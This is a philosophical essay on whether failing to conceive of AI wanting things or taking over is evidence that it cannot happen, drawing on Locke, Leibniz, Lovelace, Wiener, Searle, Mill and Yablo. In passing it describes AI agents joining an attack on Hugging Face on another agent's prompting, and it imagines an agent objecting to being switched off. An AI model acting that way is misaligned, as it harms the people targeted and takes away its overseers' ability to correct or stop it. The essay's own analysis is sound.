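# Arguments from inconceivability against AI goals, agency and takeover

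## The argument and what it is about

An argument from inconceivability concludes that something cannot happen because someone cannot imagine it or make sense of it. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), such arguments usually target the fear that AI systems could take control away from the people who built them. Some sceptics reply that they cannot conceive how a computer program could understand anything, want anything or set out to dominate anyone, and conclude that the fear has no basis. Philosophers and engineers have both made versions of this reply, and this form of argument is much older than the electronic computer.

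### Programs, agents and takeover

A program is a list of instructions that a person writes and a computer carries out. If a payroll program deducts tax at the wrong rate, someone can open the file and find the faulty line. The AI systems in this debate work differently because their main part is a learned model, a very large mathematical function whose behaviour comes from training. Engineers write the training procedure, which adjusts the numbers inside the function, often billions of them, until its outputs score well.

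Language models, the systems behind chat assistants, are the best-known case. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) describes how their training begins. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each word or word-fragment that might come next. If it gave probability p to the word that does come next, it receives a penalty of −log p, known as its surprise. The penalty is log 2 for a word given a probability of one in two, and about ten times as large for a word given one in a thousand. Training reduces the average penalty over a huge body of human writing. Later stages train the model to follow instructions and to get mathematics and code right. Nobody writes a rule for answering a question about tax, and Levine notes that even the engineers often cannot follow a model's reasoning unless the model writes it out.

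An agent is a system that selects actions according to how well they serve a goal. In the version that economists use, the goal is a function u that assigns a number to every complete course of events, and the agent follows the rule of action with the highest expected u. Agency comes in degrees. A thermostat has only a little. It keeps a room at a set temperature, but Levine points out that it would keep cooling a cold room if its output were wired to an air conditioner instead of a heater. A chess program plans many moves ahead, and a human being can pursue and revise a goal for decades. The definition doesn't require feeling or consciousness, so a system can count as an agent even if people dispute whether it really wants anything.

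An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to reach another goal, as a traveller might learn Portuguese to live in Lisbon. It can be hard to say what a learned model's final goal is. Developers often train these models by reinforcement learning, in which they choose a numerical reward to score the system's actions. Levine warns that the trained system often does not adopt that reward as its goal, especially in conditions unlike those of its training.

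Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the property of being about something. The belief that it is raining has this property because it is about the weather, while a puddle does not. The term covers beliefs and desires as well as intentions. Much of the dispute over machine understanding concerns whether the symbols inside a computer are about anything, or only seem to be to the people who read them.

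Takeover means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against human wishes. It does not require robots, hatred or even human deaths. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, count the permanent disempowerment of humanity as an existential risk alongside extinction, because humanity could never recover its full potential after either. They define misalignment as AI systems pursuing goals different from the ones people intended, and most accounts of takeover start with it.

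All of these discussions also confuse what is possible in principle with what is likely in practice. Something is possible in principle if neither logic nor the laws of nature rule it out. A shuffled pack of cards coming out in perfect order is possible in this sense, but very unlikely. How likely a takeover is depends on the machines, people and institutions that will actually exist, so a proof that nothing forbids one would not show that it is likely. A sceptic's case that takeover is improbable does not rule it out either, and even a small probability matters when the loss would be this large.

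### The argument in three lines

With the details removed, the sceptical argument runs as follows:

1. I cannot conceive how an AI could do X.
2. What cannot be conceived is impossible or very unlikely.
3. So AI will not do X.

The opening line is about the speaker, and there is usually no reason to doubt it. But the conclusion is about the world, so the argument depends on the principle that connects the two, which sceptics rarely state. This principle has a stronger and a weaker version. If what cannot be conceived is impossible, the conclusion follows as it stands. If it is only very unlikely, the most that follows is that AI will very probably not do X, and the sceptic then needs to say roughly how probable that is.

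Sceptics have used four different things as X. The first is understanding, which the philosopher John Searle denied to computers with a thought experiment about a man in a room manipulating Chinese symbols. The second is wanting, which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus tied to having a body and needs. The third is a motive to dominate. The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, among others, grant that AI may become very capable but argue that it would still lack this motive. The fourth is finding a workable route to power. Some people who would accept that an AI could be hostile and clever still cannot see what it would do next if it were shut inside a data centre.

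These claims are independent. Someone can believe that a model understands English and still deny that it wants anything. The lack of any workable route would rule out takeover directly, but a lack of understanding would matter only if takeover required the kind of understanding the sceptic has in mind. Chess programs, for example, can beat grandmasters whether or not they understand chess in that sense.

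Most of these writers give reasons, sometimes good ones, and don't rest their case on inconceivability alone. The three-line form is best used to test how much of the conclusion rests on "I cannot see how" once those reasons are removed. The older cases already need this test.

### Four older cases

In the late seventeenth century, the English philosopher John Locke set out to prove that the first, eternal being must be a mind, against the view that matter came first and produced thought. He argued that it is as impossible to conceive of unthinking matter producing a thinking being as of nothing producing matter. However finely matter is divided, and however its shape and motion change, he wrote, its particles only "knock, impel, and resist one another". But he also held that God could give the power of thought to "some systems of matter, fitly disposed", and saw no contradiction in this.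 He thought that human beings might, for all anyone knew, be such systems.

Locke was, if anything, harder on arguments from inconceivability than most of their later critics. To the objection that God cannot have made the world from nothing because nobody can conceive how, Locke replied that nobody can conceive how a thought moves a hand either, yet it does. He called it "an over-valuing ourselves" to declare a thing impossible because we cannot comprehend how it works. This is in tension with his argument about matter in the same chapter. Locke's defence would be that he claimed to see a positive conflict in the case of unaided matter, like that in a triangle with too many degrees, but only a gap in human knowledge in the case of creation. Every later version of the argument faces the same difficulty, since it is unclear whether anyone can reliably tell a conflict from a gap.

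The most famous illustration of the argument comes from Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz's *Monadology* (1714). Leibniz imagined a machine that could think, feel and perceive, enlarged in proportion until a visitor could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find parts pushing on other parts and "never anything by which to explain a perception". Leibniz concluded that perception must belong to something without parts, and so not to any machine. He is probably right about what the visitor would notice, but his conclusion assumes that any explanation of perception would be visible to someone walking among the parts.

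How much Leibniz's mill argument relies on a failure to conceive depends on how it is read. Stewart Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, remarks that it is not clear how the argument works, and lists inexplicability and the unity of the conscious subject among the starting points that interpreters have proposed. In a letter of 1702, Leibniz had concluded that a machine cannot perceive by defining perception as the expression of many things in one simple thing. A machine has parts, so it fails this definition whatever anyone can imagine. *Leibniz on Internal Action and Why Mills Can't Think* offers another route, through the premise that perception is active and matter passive. A reader who rejects these premises has only the imagined mill as a reason to accept the conclusion.

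Ada Lovelace's remark of 1843 is about an actual design, the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose calculating machine that Charles Babbage had planned but never finished. To head off exaggerated ideas of its powers, she wrote in a note reprinted in full in *Ada Lovelace* (2012) that the Engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and can do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She reasoned from how the Engine would work, so this is hardly a failure of imagination. The limit is also narrower than people who repeat it tend to suppose. Lovelace allowed that the Engine could produce results nobody had worked out, provided somebody knew the series of operations. That condition fits a program very well but a learned model badly, because engineers know the operations of training but not the operations by which the trained model answers.

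By 1960 a popular version of Lovelace's remark had become a reason not to worry about machines. Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, attacked it directly. Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that people believed nothing could come out of a machine that had not been put into it, inferred that machines must always remain subject to their makers, and on that basis dismissed the prediction of the Victorian writer Samuel Butler that machines might take control of mankind. (Press coverage duly called Wiener a new and better-educated Butler, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist*.)

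Wiener's counterexample was a program for playing checkers. It scored possible moves by weighing factors such as pieces lost and mobility. Between games it reviewed past games and changed the weights to match those that had ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people might in principle come to understand any machine they could build. In practice, the machine works faster than its makers can follow, and they may not understand what it is doing until long after the damage is done. None of this involved a machine with a will of its own. In one of Wiener's examples, a bottle factory set to maximise output bankrupts its owner by making bottles that can't be sold.

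Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written the checkers program in question, replied in *Science* that September. Samuel wrote that a machine "does not possess a will" and that nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel argues that any intentions a machine seems to have are the programmer's own, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from these by rules the programmer laid down. Anyone who thinks otherwise, according to Samuel, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. Samuel plainly expected readers to find both options absurd. Many philosophers and scientists would accept something close to the second, at least the claim that a physical mechanism produces human choices, so the argument would not persuade them.

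Samuel's denial is also partly a matter of words. *Can Machines Think*, a philosophical article, cites a dictionary that defines a machine by contrast with "a being having life, consciousness and will". Samuel was right by that definition, but it doesn't help an owner predict what a computer will do. Samuel's concession about subsidiary intentions matters more. Samuel allowed that machines have these intentions, now called instrumental goals, or something that looks like them, and that is enough for Wiener's bottle factory to go wrong.

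Two decades later, Samuel (1981) still held this view in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*. Wiener had written in an older paper that the danger of machines was not that of "an independent will", and Samuel judged this conclusion still valid despite all the changes in computers since. In a draft dated one day earlier, Samuel had criticised the same paper for underestimating what computers would be able to do, writing that Wiener "erred in assuming that the difficult was, in fact, impossible". The two judgements are consistent, since a will may be a different kind of thing from a skill, but Samuel does not seem to have considered that the conclusion about will might rest on the same mistake.

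Levine calls the view that software cannot have goals "an old reflex" and thinks it is correct for calculators and compilers but not for AI agents. Levine cites the hacking of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of breaking into the site after another AI agent, not a human, supplied it. Samuel could still have called that goal subsidiary and traced it back to whoever started the first agent. But Samuel could no longer have said that the goal resulted from rules a programmer had specified, because no programmer specifies the rules a learned model follows.

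Sceptics who cannot conceive how an AI could want power have distinguished predecessors, some of whom saw that being unable to conceive of something is weak evidence against it. The first question is whether such a failure is evidence of anything, and under what conditions. The second concerns the many people who can easily imagine an AI takeover in some detail. If failing to imagine something is poor evidence that it cannot happen, is imagining it any better evidence that it can?

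## Three ways of failing to conceive something

People who say "I cannot conceive it" may have found a contradiction in the idea, may have repeatedly tried and failed to imagine a case in which it would be true, or may not see how it would come about. Locke needed a similar distinction, between a contradiction in an idea and a gap in human knowledge. Whether any of these failures is evidence of impossibility depends partly on which one a speaker means, and speakers don't always know which they mean.

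### Contradictions, failed attempts and missing explanations

A round square is the standard example of a contradiction. A square has four corners and a round figure has none, so we can tell that a round square is impossible without trying to draw one. Anyone who sees the contradiction can explain it to others. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in *Conceivability*, gives the similar examples of a four-sided triangle and a greatest integer. He also describes the nonsense of giving a thing a feature that nothing of its type could have, such as a yellow duty towards one's children. A sceptic who thinks that a program with desires is nonsense of this kind would need to explain what about programs rules desires out. Rescher warns that people are tempted to call a claim meaningless when they merely fail to understand it.

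Failed attempts are different because the person has no proof. Suppose someone tries to imagine a surface that is red all over and green all over at once. They think of stripes, then of a fabric that changes colour as it moves, then of a mixture that comes out brown. None of these fits the description. They may well conclude that nothing could, but their only evidence is that their attempts have failed.

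When people say in ordinary talk that they can't conceive something, they most often mean that they lack an explanation for it. Rescher's example is a speaker who cannot conceive how a woman realised that a man disliked her, since he was such a good actor. Rescher points out that the speaker has no trouble conceiving that she realised it, but doesn't know how she did.

"Inconceivable" is also used more loosely to mean little more than "certainly false". Rescher counts a fact as inconceivable to people who unshakably believe its contrary, and says that flying pigs are inconceivable to most of us in this sense, though anyone can imagine one. A sceptic who calls an AI takeover inconceivable in this sense has firmly stated a conclusion but has not yet given a reason for it.

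### Yablo's two tests

The philosopher Stephen Yablo proposed definitions in *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993) that help to sort these cases. In these definitions, a "world" is a complete way things might be, although in practice people imagine only part of one.

- A claim is conceivable for me if I can imagine a world that I take to verify it.
- A claim is inconceivable for me if I cannot imagine any world that I do not take to falsify it.

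Here, verifying a claim means making it true, and falsifying it means making it false. Imagining a world doesn't require a mental picture. Nobody can accurately picture a polygon with a thousand sides, as Rescher notes, but people can describe one and think about it. Both definitions are relative to a person, so a claim can be conceivable for one person and inconceivable for another.

The second definition requires more than failing the first. You could sort all the worlds you can imagine into three piles: those you take to make the claim true, those you take to make it false, and those where you can't tell. The claim is conceivable if the "true" pile has at least one world in it, and fails the first definition if that pile is empty. To be inconceivable, it also needs the "can't tell" pile to be empty, so that every world you can imagine is in the "false" pile.

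The remaining claims have nothing in the "true" pile and something in the "can't tell" pile. They are neither conceivable nor inconceivable. Yablo called them undecidable, but logicians use that word for something else, so "undecided by imagination" is safer. The size of the "false" pile makes no difference. Such a claim is still undecided if someone can imagine a thousand worlds in which it is false and only one that they can't place.

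Someone who sees a contradiction in a claim judges it false in every possible world at once. Failed attempts to conceive of a claim being true make it inconceivable only if each attempt ended in a situation the person took to make the claim false. If some attempts ended in doubt, the claim is undecided. Lacking an explanation of how a claim could be true does not settle whether it is true or false in any world. In Rescher's example, the woman's situation counts as one where the claim is true, even though nobody can explain how she knew.

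### Four test cases

The round square is inconceivable by Yablo's definition for anyone who understands the two words. The claim that 1 + 1 = 3 is also inconceivable, but people can reach that verdict either by trying and failing to imagine it or by finding a contradiction. A child might imagine putting one apple next to another and finding three, but then the child has imagined a third apple turning up, and one apple and one apple still make two. Or the child might imagine a country where people write "3" for the number two, which changes the language but not the arithmetic. After a few such attempts the child gives up. Someone who knows that 2 is short for 1 + 1, and 3 for 2 + 1, can instead reason that if 1 + 1 were 3, then 2 would equal 2 + 1, and subtracting 2 from both sides would give the contradiction 0 = 1.

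Whether parallel lines can meet depends on what "parallel" means. If parallel lines are by definition straight lines in a plane that never meet, then meeting parallels are a contradiction, like a round square. But if two lines count as parallel when they both cross a third line at right angles, whether they can meet depends on the surface. They never meet on a flat sheet of paper, but on a globe, two lines of longitude both cross the equator at right angles and meet at the poles. Lines of longitude are also the straightest lines that a globe's surface allows. Someone who thought only of flat surfaces could repeatedly fail to imagine such lines meeting and wrongly conclude that they never can, when the failures reflected only the cases that person had thought to try.

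The remaining case is an unproved mathematical conjecture. The best-known one is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. A zero of this function is a complex number at which its value is 0. The hypothesis is that every zero has a real part of exactly 1/2, apart from some well-understood ones called trivial. It was still open in May 2026, and Howlett (2026) described it in *Why no one is trying to solve math’s greatest mystery* as a problem hardly anyone was trying to solve.

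A mathematician who tried that month to imagine the hypothesis being false could have pictured a computer printing out a zero with real part 0.6, and colleagues agreeing that the hypothesis had been refuted. But computers and colleagues make mistakes, so the same scene could take place in a world where the hypothesis was true. Picturing a celebrated proof would not have helped either, because celebrated proofs can also be mistaken. Neither the hypothesis nor its denial was conceivable by Yablo's definition, and neither was inconceivable. Yablo gave a similar verdict on Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes. No thought experiment he could perform made it seem either possible or impossible.

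On 20 November 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the AI model Claude and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that it was correct. Denying the hypothesis therefore leads to a contradiction, and it already did in May, when imagination could not settle the matter. An undecided claim can turn out to be either true or impossible.

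The proof is 17 million lines long, so nobody sees this contradiction the way people see what is wrong with a round square. Yet a mathematician who trusts the checkers will now take every world they can imagine to be one in which the hypothesis is true, which makes its denial inconceivable for them by Yablo's definition. Their imagination has not improved since May, but they know something they didn't know then. Whether people take a claim to be true in an imagined world depends on what they already believe about that world, and this also applies to worlds with computers in them.

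### Being unwilling to imagine

Sometimes a person who says "I can't imagine it" hasn't really tried. Philosophers have studied something close to this, called imaginative resistance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imaginative Resistance* describes it as the difficulty that otherwise competent imaginers have with some of what fiction asks them to imagine. Readers who accept time travel and talking animals balk at a story whose narrator says that Giselda did the right thing in killing her baby, because it was a girl.

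One group of theories holds that readers can't imagine this. The philosopher Kendall Walton, who devised the Giselda example, suspects that people can't imagine right and wrong depending on the facts in a different way than they think they do. Gendler (2000), in *The Puzzle of Imaginative Resistance*, argues instead that readers are mainly unwilling. They sense that the author wants them to apply the story's moral outlook to the actual world, and they refuse.

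Gendler wrote a story, *The Tower of Goldbach*, in which twelve both is and is not the sum of five and seven, to show that impossibility isn't what stops readers from imagining something. Readers can follow the story by attending to one part at a time. Gendler revised the theory in 2006, giving less weight to desire and more to the principles that settle what is true in a story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers doubt that there is a special phenomenon to explain.

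Gendler's story is a problem for the view that contradictions can never be imagined. A proposal by Emine Hande Tuna, also described in the encyclopedia, suggests a reply. Tuna distinguishes selective imagining, which needs to make sense only locally, from panoramic imagining, which covers the whole story and has to be consistent throughout. A reader can imagine *The Tower of Goldbach* selectively. But Yablo's test requires imagining a world, which seems to need something closer to panoramic imagining, and the story could not be imagined that way.

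Unwillingness could also affect arguments about AI. Someone who thinks of machine takeover as a film plot may feel foolish taking it seriously, and stop before imagining it in any detail. Adam Green, another philosopher in this debate, argues that people shift from open deliberation to enforcing limits on it when their moral community finds a view unacceptable. Green is writing about morality, so applying his idea to technical forecasts is a guess. We also can't tell from the words "I can't imagine it" that a speaker was unwilling, and it would be unfair to assume so of a sceptic who has given reasons. But someone who refuses to imagine something hasn't sorted possible worlds into those where it happens and those where it doesn't, so the refusal can't show that it is inconceivable.

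### What the sceptics wrote

The best-known sceptics report less failure to conceive than their reputation suggests. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle wrote that formal symbol manipulations "by themselves don't have any intentionality". This is an assertion about symbols, not about what Searle can imagine. If it resembles any of the three failures, it is the discovery of a contradiction, since Searle thinks that running a program is purely formal and that form alone cannot supply meaning. The words "by themselves" limit the claim a good deal. Searle accepted that human brains run programs and also understand, so he could conceive of something that does both. He denied that running the program could be enough for understanding.

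Dreyfus, who tied wanting to the body, wrote in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed and How Fixing It Would Require Making It More Heideggerian* (2007) that supercomputers with detailed models of human bodies and brains might seem to make sense in the imagination of a futurist like Ray Kurzweil, but had no chance of existing in the real world. This comes close to conceding that they are conceivable. His objection is about getting from the idea to the machine, so it is at most a missing explanation. It is also a forecast about engineering, which people can check without relying on anyone's imagination.

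In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun and Zador wrote that intelligence "does not generate the drive for domination, any more than horns do". They are making a claim about cause and effect, not reporting a failure to conceive something. Horned animals and intelligent animals that fight for rank are both easy to imagine. LeCun and Zador deny only that the horns or the intelligence produce the drive. They may be right, but an AI could still get the drive from another source.

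Each of these sentences belongs to a longer argument that has to be judged on its premises, but the remark "I do not see how a program could want anything" often has no argument behind it. On its face, it is a complaint about a missing explanation, which leaves open whether the speaker can conceive of a program that wants something. To find out, one would have to ask the speaker about particular programs.

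Nearly everyone will say that a payroll program wants nothing and put it in the "false" pile. Now suppose an AI agent has pursued one project for several years. It finds ways around obstacles, gives up lesser aims to protect the main one, and objects when its owners propose to switch it off. The speaker can imagine all this without much trouble. Does the agent want its project to succeed, or does it only behave as if it did?

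Some people will answer that the agent certainly wants nothing, and will say the same of any program anyone describes. The claim is inconceivable for them, probably because they hold a principle such as Searle's about symbols or Dreyfus's about bodies, and the discussion should then turn to that principle. Others will say that the agent obviously wants something but that they can't see how anyone would build it. The claim is conceivable for them. But people whose only objection is that they don't see how the claim could be true will usually have to say that they can't tell whether the agent wants anything. They know of no contradiction in the claim, and the agent's behaviour doesn't settle the question for them. The claim is undecided for them, and imagining more payroll programs doesn't change that.

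The visitor to Leibniz's mill is in the same position. Finding nothing that would explain a perception doesn't show that the mill does not perceive. Leibniz's further premises would imply that it doesn't, but a visitor who doesn't share them can't tell whether it does.

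## When failure to conceive is evidence of impossibility

In the 1840s two English philosophers, William Whewell and John Stuart Mill, disagreed about whether our failure to conceive something is evidence that it is impossible. Whewell held that we recognise necessary truths by our inability to conceive their opposites. For example, nobody can imagine three and two making seven. He thought experience could never have taught us that they must make five, because it shows only what has happened so far. Mill answered in *A System of Logic*, first published in 1843, that our power to conceive something has "very little to do with the possibility of the thing in itself". He thought it depended on the history and habits of our own minds.

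### Mill against Whewell

Mill explained this by association: people who have only ever met two things together find it harder and harder to think of them apart, until they can't. They then mistake this acquired incapacity for a fact about nature. Educated people once refused to believe in the antipodes, the inhabited lands on the far side of the Earth, because they could not conceive of gravity pulling upwards. The followers of Descartes rejected Newton's theory of gravitation because they could not conceive of a body acting where it is not. They held instead that invisible whirlpools of matter carried the planets round. Leibniz wrote that God could not make a free body circle a distant centre without adding other bodies to push it, assigning an angel to move it, or performing a miracle.

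Mill took his best example from Whewell. Chemists had recently discovered that elements combine only in fixed proportions. Whewell granted that nobody could have established this law without laborious experiments, but suggested that, now we know it, we cannot conceive of a world in which it is false. In such a world, salts, stones and ores would shade gradually into one another. Mill was astonished that, while the law's discoverer was still alive, Whewell had already thought about it for so long that he could not imagine it being false. Everyone else could easily imagine this, since ordinary mixtures can contain their ingredients in any proportion.

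Whewell replied that he had been misunderstood. He had meant only that future chemists might come to see the law as necessary. The test, he said, is what we can distinctly conceive, which depends on how clear our ideas are. A beginner in geometry may see nothing absurd in two straight lines enclosing a space. This reply is fair, and it would explain why experts find things inconceivable that novices accept. But it also makes the test hard to use, because people with unclear ideas seldom know that their ideas are unclear.

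Mill explained the expert's inability differently. A chemist who has thoroughly absorbed a law keeps the supporting facts in mind as part of a picture of the world. A rival theory contradicts those facts, and nobody can conceive a contradiction. So the chemist rejects the theory because it conflicts with experience, but believes that it is inconceivable in itself. Mathematicians who find the denial of the Riemann hypothesis inconceivable have been in a similar position since the hypothesis was proved in November 2026, except that a proof changed their view rather than an experiment.

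In a later chapter Mill revised his account of the antipodes. "Inconceivable" can mean that we cannot form an idea of something or that we cannot believe it, and Mill complained that arguments from inconceivability usually switch from one meaning to the other. People could easily picture men standing on the underside of the Earth, but they could not believe that the men would stay there. The antipodes were still inconceivable to them by Yablo's definition, because their false belief about gravity made them take every such scene to be one in which the men fell off.

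### Spencer's universal postulate

Herbert Spencer, a philosopher of the next generation, agreed with Mill that axioms are early lessons of experience but still made inconceivability the final test of truth. He argued that we can have no better ground for a belief than that we cannot help holding it, and that the only way to test this is to try to conceive the opposite. If we fail, the belief passes. He called this principle the universal postulate. He admitted that people had often wrongly declared things inconceivable, but he replied that people have also made millions of mistakes in logic, and nobody concludes that logical inference is worthless.

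Spencer defended the test by arguing that the mind keeps a kind of record of experience. If a regularity in nature has no exceptions, our experience of it has none either, and eventually we become unable to conceive of one. Mill asked why anyone should consult this record when the experience itself is available. Examining the experience directly also lets us judge how strong the evidence is, since a regularity with no known exceptions may still have some. Every known metal sank in water until Humphry Davy discovered potassium, and every swan known to Europeans was white until they reached Australia. The record is also unreliable. The Cartesians saw heavy bodies fall every day with nothing visibly pushing them, yet could not conceive of motion without contact. Mill wrote that their sense of what was conceivable "dominated and overrode their experience".

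Spencer relied more on a second argument, that we have no alternative to the test. He argued that we accept each step in a proof because we cannot conceive that the conclusion fails to follow, so anyone who rejects the test must reject all reasoning. He inferred that the safest conclusion is the one that uses the test the fewest times, and that a long argument should therefore never overturn an immediate belief such as the belief in matter. Mill pointed out that an argument of a hundred steps may rely on the same axiom a hundred times, which creates only one chance of error. Otherwise the long proofs of mathematics would be among the least certain things we know.

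Spencer was partly right, though. When we check a proof, at some point we just see that a step cannot fail, and we would not get far without trusting that judgment. But such steps are small enough for a person to grasp completely, and it does not follow that we should trust the same feeling about a question as large as whether a machine could want something.

Mill's examples refute the strong version of the inconceivability thesis, that whatever is inconceivable is impossible. They are much weaker against the evidential version, that inconceivability is evidence of impossibility. Mill collected cases in which people found something inconceivable and were wrong, but he did not count the cases in which they were right. Most of those, such as failures to imagine a round square, are too ordinary for anyone to record. His examples therefore show that people make this mistake but not how often,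 just as a list of wrongful convictions does not show how reliable courts are.

### Three objections to the evidential version

Philosophers have written a lot about whether conceivability is a guide to possibility, but very little about whether inconceivability is a guide to impossibility. In *Conceivability and the Epistemology of Modality*, Steffensen (2015) thinks they have dismissed the second idea too quickly and answers three objections to it.

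The most familiar objection is that imagination has limits. If inconceivability entailed impossibility, everything possible would have to be conceivable, and there is no reason to expect this. The philosopher René van Woudenberg says that fatigue, drugs or an unusually dull moment might stop someone from conceiving a possible situation. Gregory (2004), in *Imagining Possibilities*, gives the counterexample that he cannot imagine parallel lines meeting, although they can. A defender of the strong version might reply that Gregory was tacitly thinking of flat space, where parallel lines cannot meet. Steffensen doubts that every counterexample can be explained away like this, and retreats to the evidential version, which can be true despite many counterexamples.

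The evidential version can hold even if we cannot conceive of most possible things. Suppose someone considers 100 possible claims and 100 impossible ones, and can conceive of 40 of the possible claims and none of the impossible ones. Of the 160 claims they cannot conceive of, 100 are impossible. Failing to conceive of a claim therefore raises the chance that it is impossible from 50% to about 63%. Steffensen's reply works, but in a case like this it leaves the sceptic with only weak evidence.

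Another objection is that a negative is hard to establish. You can show that something is conceivable by conceiving it, but your failure to conceive it doesn't show that nobody could. Steffensen answers that merely conceiving something doesn't prove much either. In antiquity people could imagine Hesperus, the evening star, outlasting Phosphorus, the morning star. Both are the planet Venus, and nobody who keeps this in mind can imagine one outlasting the other. So conceiving something is good evidence that it is possible only if we can still conceive it whatever relevant truths we bear in mind, and nobody can go through all of them. On this account the negative is easier to establish, because it takes only one truth that makes the thing impossible to imagine.

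The remaining objection is that failing to conceive of something gives us no evidence that it is impossible. When we conceive of something, it seems possible, much as a thing we see seems to be there. When we fail, we have no scene in mind that could seem impossible. Steffensen suspects that failure sometimes comes with a feeling of impossibility. Someone who repeatedly tries to imagine one and one making three has a different experience from a football fan who would rather not imagine Barcelona losing tomorrow. But Steffensen does not rely on this feeling, because evidence doesn't have to be an appearance. He offers three models of how a failure could count as evidence without any appearance of impossibility.

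### Learning from how an attempt fails

One of Steffensen's models concerns how an attempt to imagine something breaks down. Someone who tries to merge a square with a circle can imagine each shape, but finds that every way of combining them destroys one or the other. The same happens in reverse with the well-known drawing of a fork that seems to have three prongs at one end and two at the other. It looks like an object until we try to take it apart in imagination and find that the middle prong doesn't belong to anything.

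These failures are informative because the person understands the ideas involved well enough to see where they conflict. A person who cannot imagine a program wanting something usually lacks that understanding. To find a conflict, they would need a clear idea of what wanting consists in and of what goes on inside the program. If either idea is vague, they may fail to imagine it even when there is no conflict.

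Another model treats impossibility as the best explanation of a failure to conceive something. Steffensen took this model from Gregory, who was much less confident about it. Given that Venus and Mars are different planets, we can't imagine Venus being Mars, because we would have to imagine one planet being a different planet. Gregory suggests that the best explanation may be that Venus could not have been Mars. If so, we have learned something about the planets and not just about ourselves.

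Gregory gives several reasons for caution about inferring impossibility from a failure to conceive of something. We may be starting from a false supposition. Someone who firmly believes that Hesperus is Mars will be unable to imagine that it is Venus, even though it is. Human limitations will also often explain the failure just as well as impossibility would. Gregory thinks they are enough to explain why we can't imagine a world with hundreds of dimensions. He also thinks it should take more to convince us that something is impossible than that it is possible, because something is possible if it is true in at least one possible world, but impossible only if it is false in all of them. He considers it an open question whether we can justify the inference.

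Steffensen thinks Gregory trusted failures of imagination too little and successes too much, since people may also succeed in imagining something because they imagine it carelessly. He adds that people can use failures as a sort of experiment. If someone can imagine a thing under some suppositions but not others, they have learned what stops them from imagining it. A sceptic might be able to imagine a machine that wants something until somebody mentions that it works by running a program, which would show the sceptic which belief to examine.

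But it would not settle the matter. People who refused to believe in the antipodes could imagine distant inhabited countries. They got into difficulty when they supposed, correctly, that the Earth was round and that these countries were underneath it. Their mistake was a further belief, which they probably never thought to question, that everything falls in the same direction. A sceptic who gets stuck on the word "program" could be relying on a similar unexamined belief.

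### The detective at the window

Steffensen's other model starts from an example by the philosopher Bob Hale. After a burglary, an experienced detective searches a window for signs of forced entry. She finds none and concludes that the burglar did not come in that way. Her conclusion is reasonable if a burglar using the window would have left traces and she would have found them. If she had only glanced at the window, she could not assume that she would have found any traces.

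Hale used the example to argue that if we search thoroughly for a reason why something must be false and find none, we may conclude that it is possible. Steffensen objects that checking a claim against 110 necessary truths tells us nothing about whether it conflicts with the 111th. He thinks the reasoning works better in the other direction. To look for evidence that something is possible, we try to conceive it, so a long and careful search that ends in failure may be evidence that it is impossible. He adapts the detective's two assumptions:

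- Had the thing been possible, it would have been conceivable.
- Had it been conceivable, this person would have conceived it.

A world with hundreds of dimensions may fail the first condition, because it could be possible and still be beyond any human imagination. Van Woudenberg's tired philosopher fails the second, and rest and further attempts would help. But trying harder doesn't always help. The Cartesians thought carefully about motion for decades and still couldn't conceive what later generations conceived easily, because they had all learned the same principle and kept applying it.

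We rarely know for certain that either condition holds, so we can ask how probable each one is. Let d, the hit rate, be the probability that a person would conceive something if it were possible. It equals the probability that the thing would be conceivable if it were possible, multiplied by the probability that this person would then conceive it. If these two probabilities are equal, each must be about 0.95 for the hit rate to reach 0.9. We also need the false-alarm rate, f, the probability that the person would seem to conceive the thing if it were impossible.

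Now suppose the person tries and fails. If the thing is possible, the probability of this was 1 − d, and if it is impossible, the probability was 1 − f. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, the probability that the thing is possible, given the failure, is

P(possible) × (1 − d) / P(failure),

and the probability that it is impossible, given the failure, is

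P(impossible) × (1 − f) / P(failure).

Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that the thing is possible, and P(failure) cancels out:

new odds = old odds × (1 − d)/(1 − f).

If the fraction at the end is 1, the failure to conceive of something is no evidence that it is impossible. The closer the fraction is to 0, the stronger the evidence. The table shows some cases, and its last column assumes a starting probability of 50% that the thing is possible.

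| Hit rate d | False-alarm rate f | A failure multiplies the odds by | Chance that it is possible, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.89 | 47% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.56 | 36% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 20% |

With a hit rate of 0.2, failing to conceive of something is almost no evidence that it is impossible, because the person would probably have failed even if it were possible. With a hit rate of 0.9 and the same false-alarm rate, failure is strong evidence, and it multiplies the odds that the thing is possible by 0.11. The conclusion still depends on the person's prior confidence, so someone who was 90% sure that the thing was possible should end up at about 50%.

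The strong version of the inconceivability thesis requires d to be exactly 1, so that a possible thing is never missed and a failure brings the odds down to zero. The evidential version requires only that d be greater than f. This requirement is very modest, which explains why Steffensen could defend it, but evidence that meets it can still be weak. A low false-alarm rate can't make up for a low hit rate. If d is 0.2, a failure can never reduce the odds by more than a fifth, however careful the person is about what they claim to conceive.

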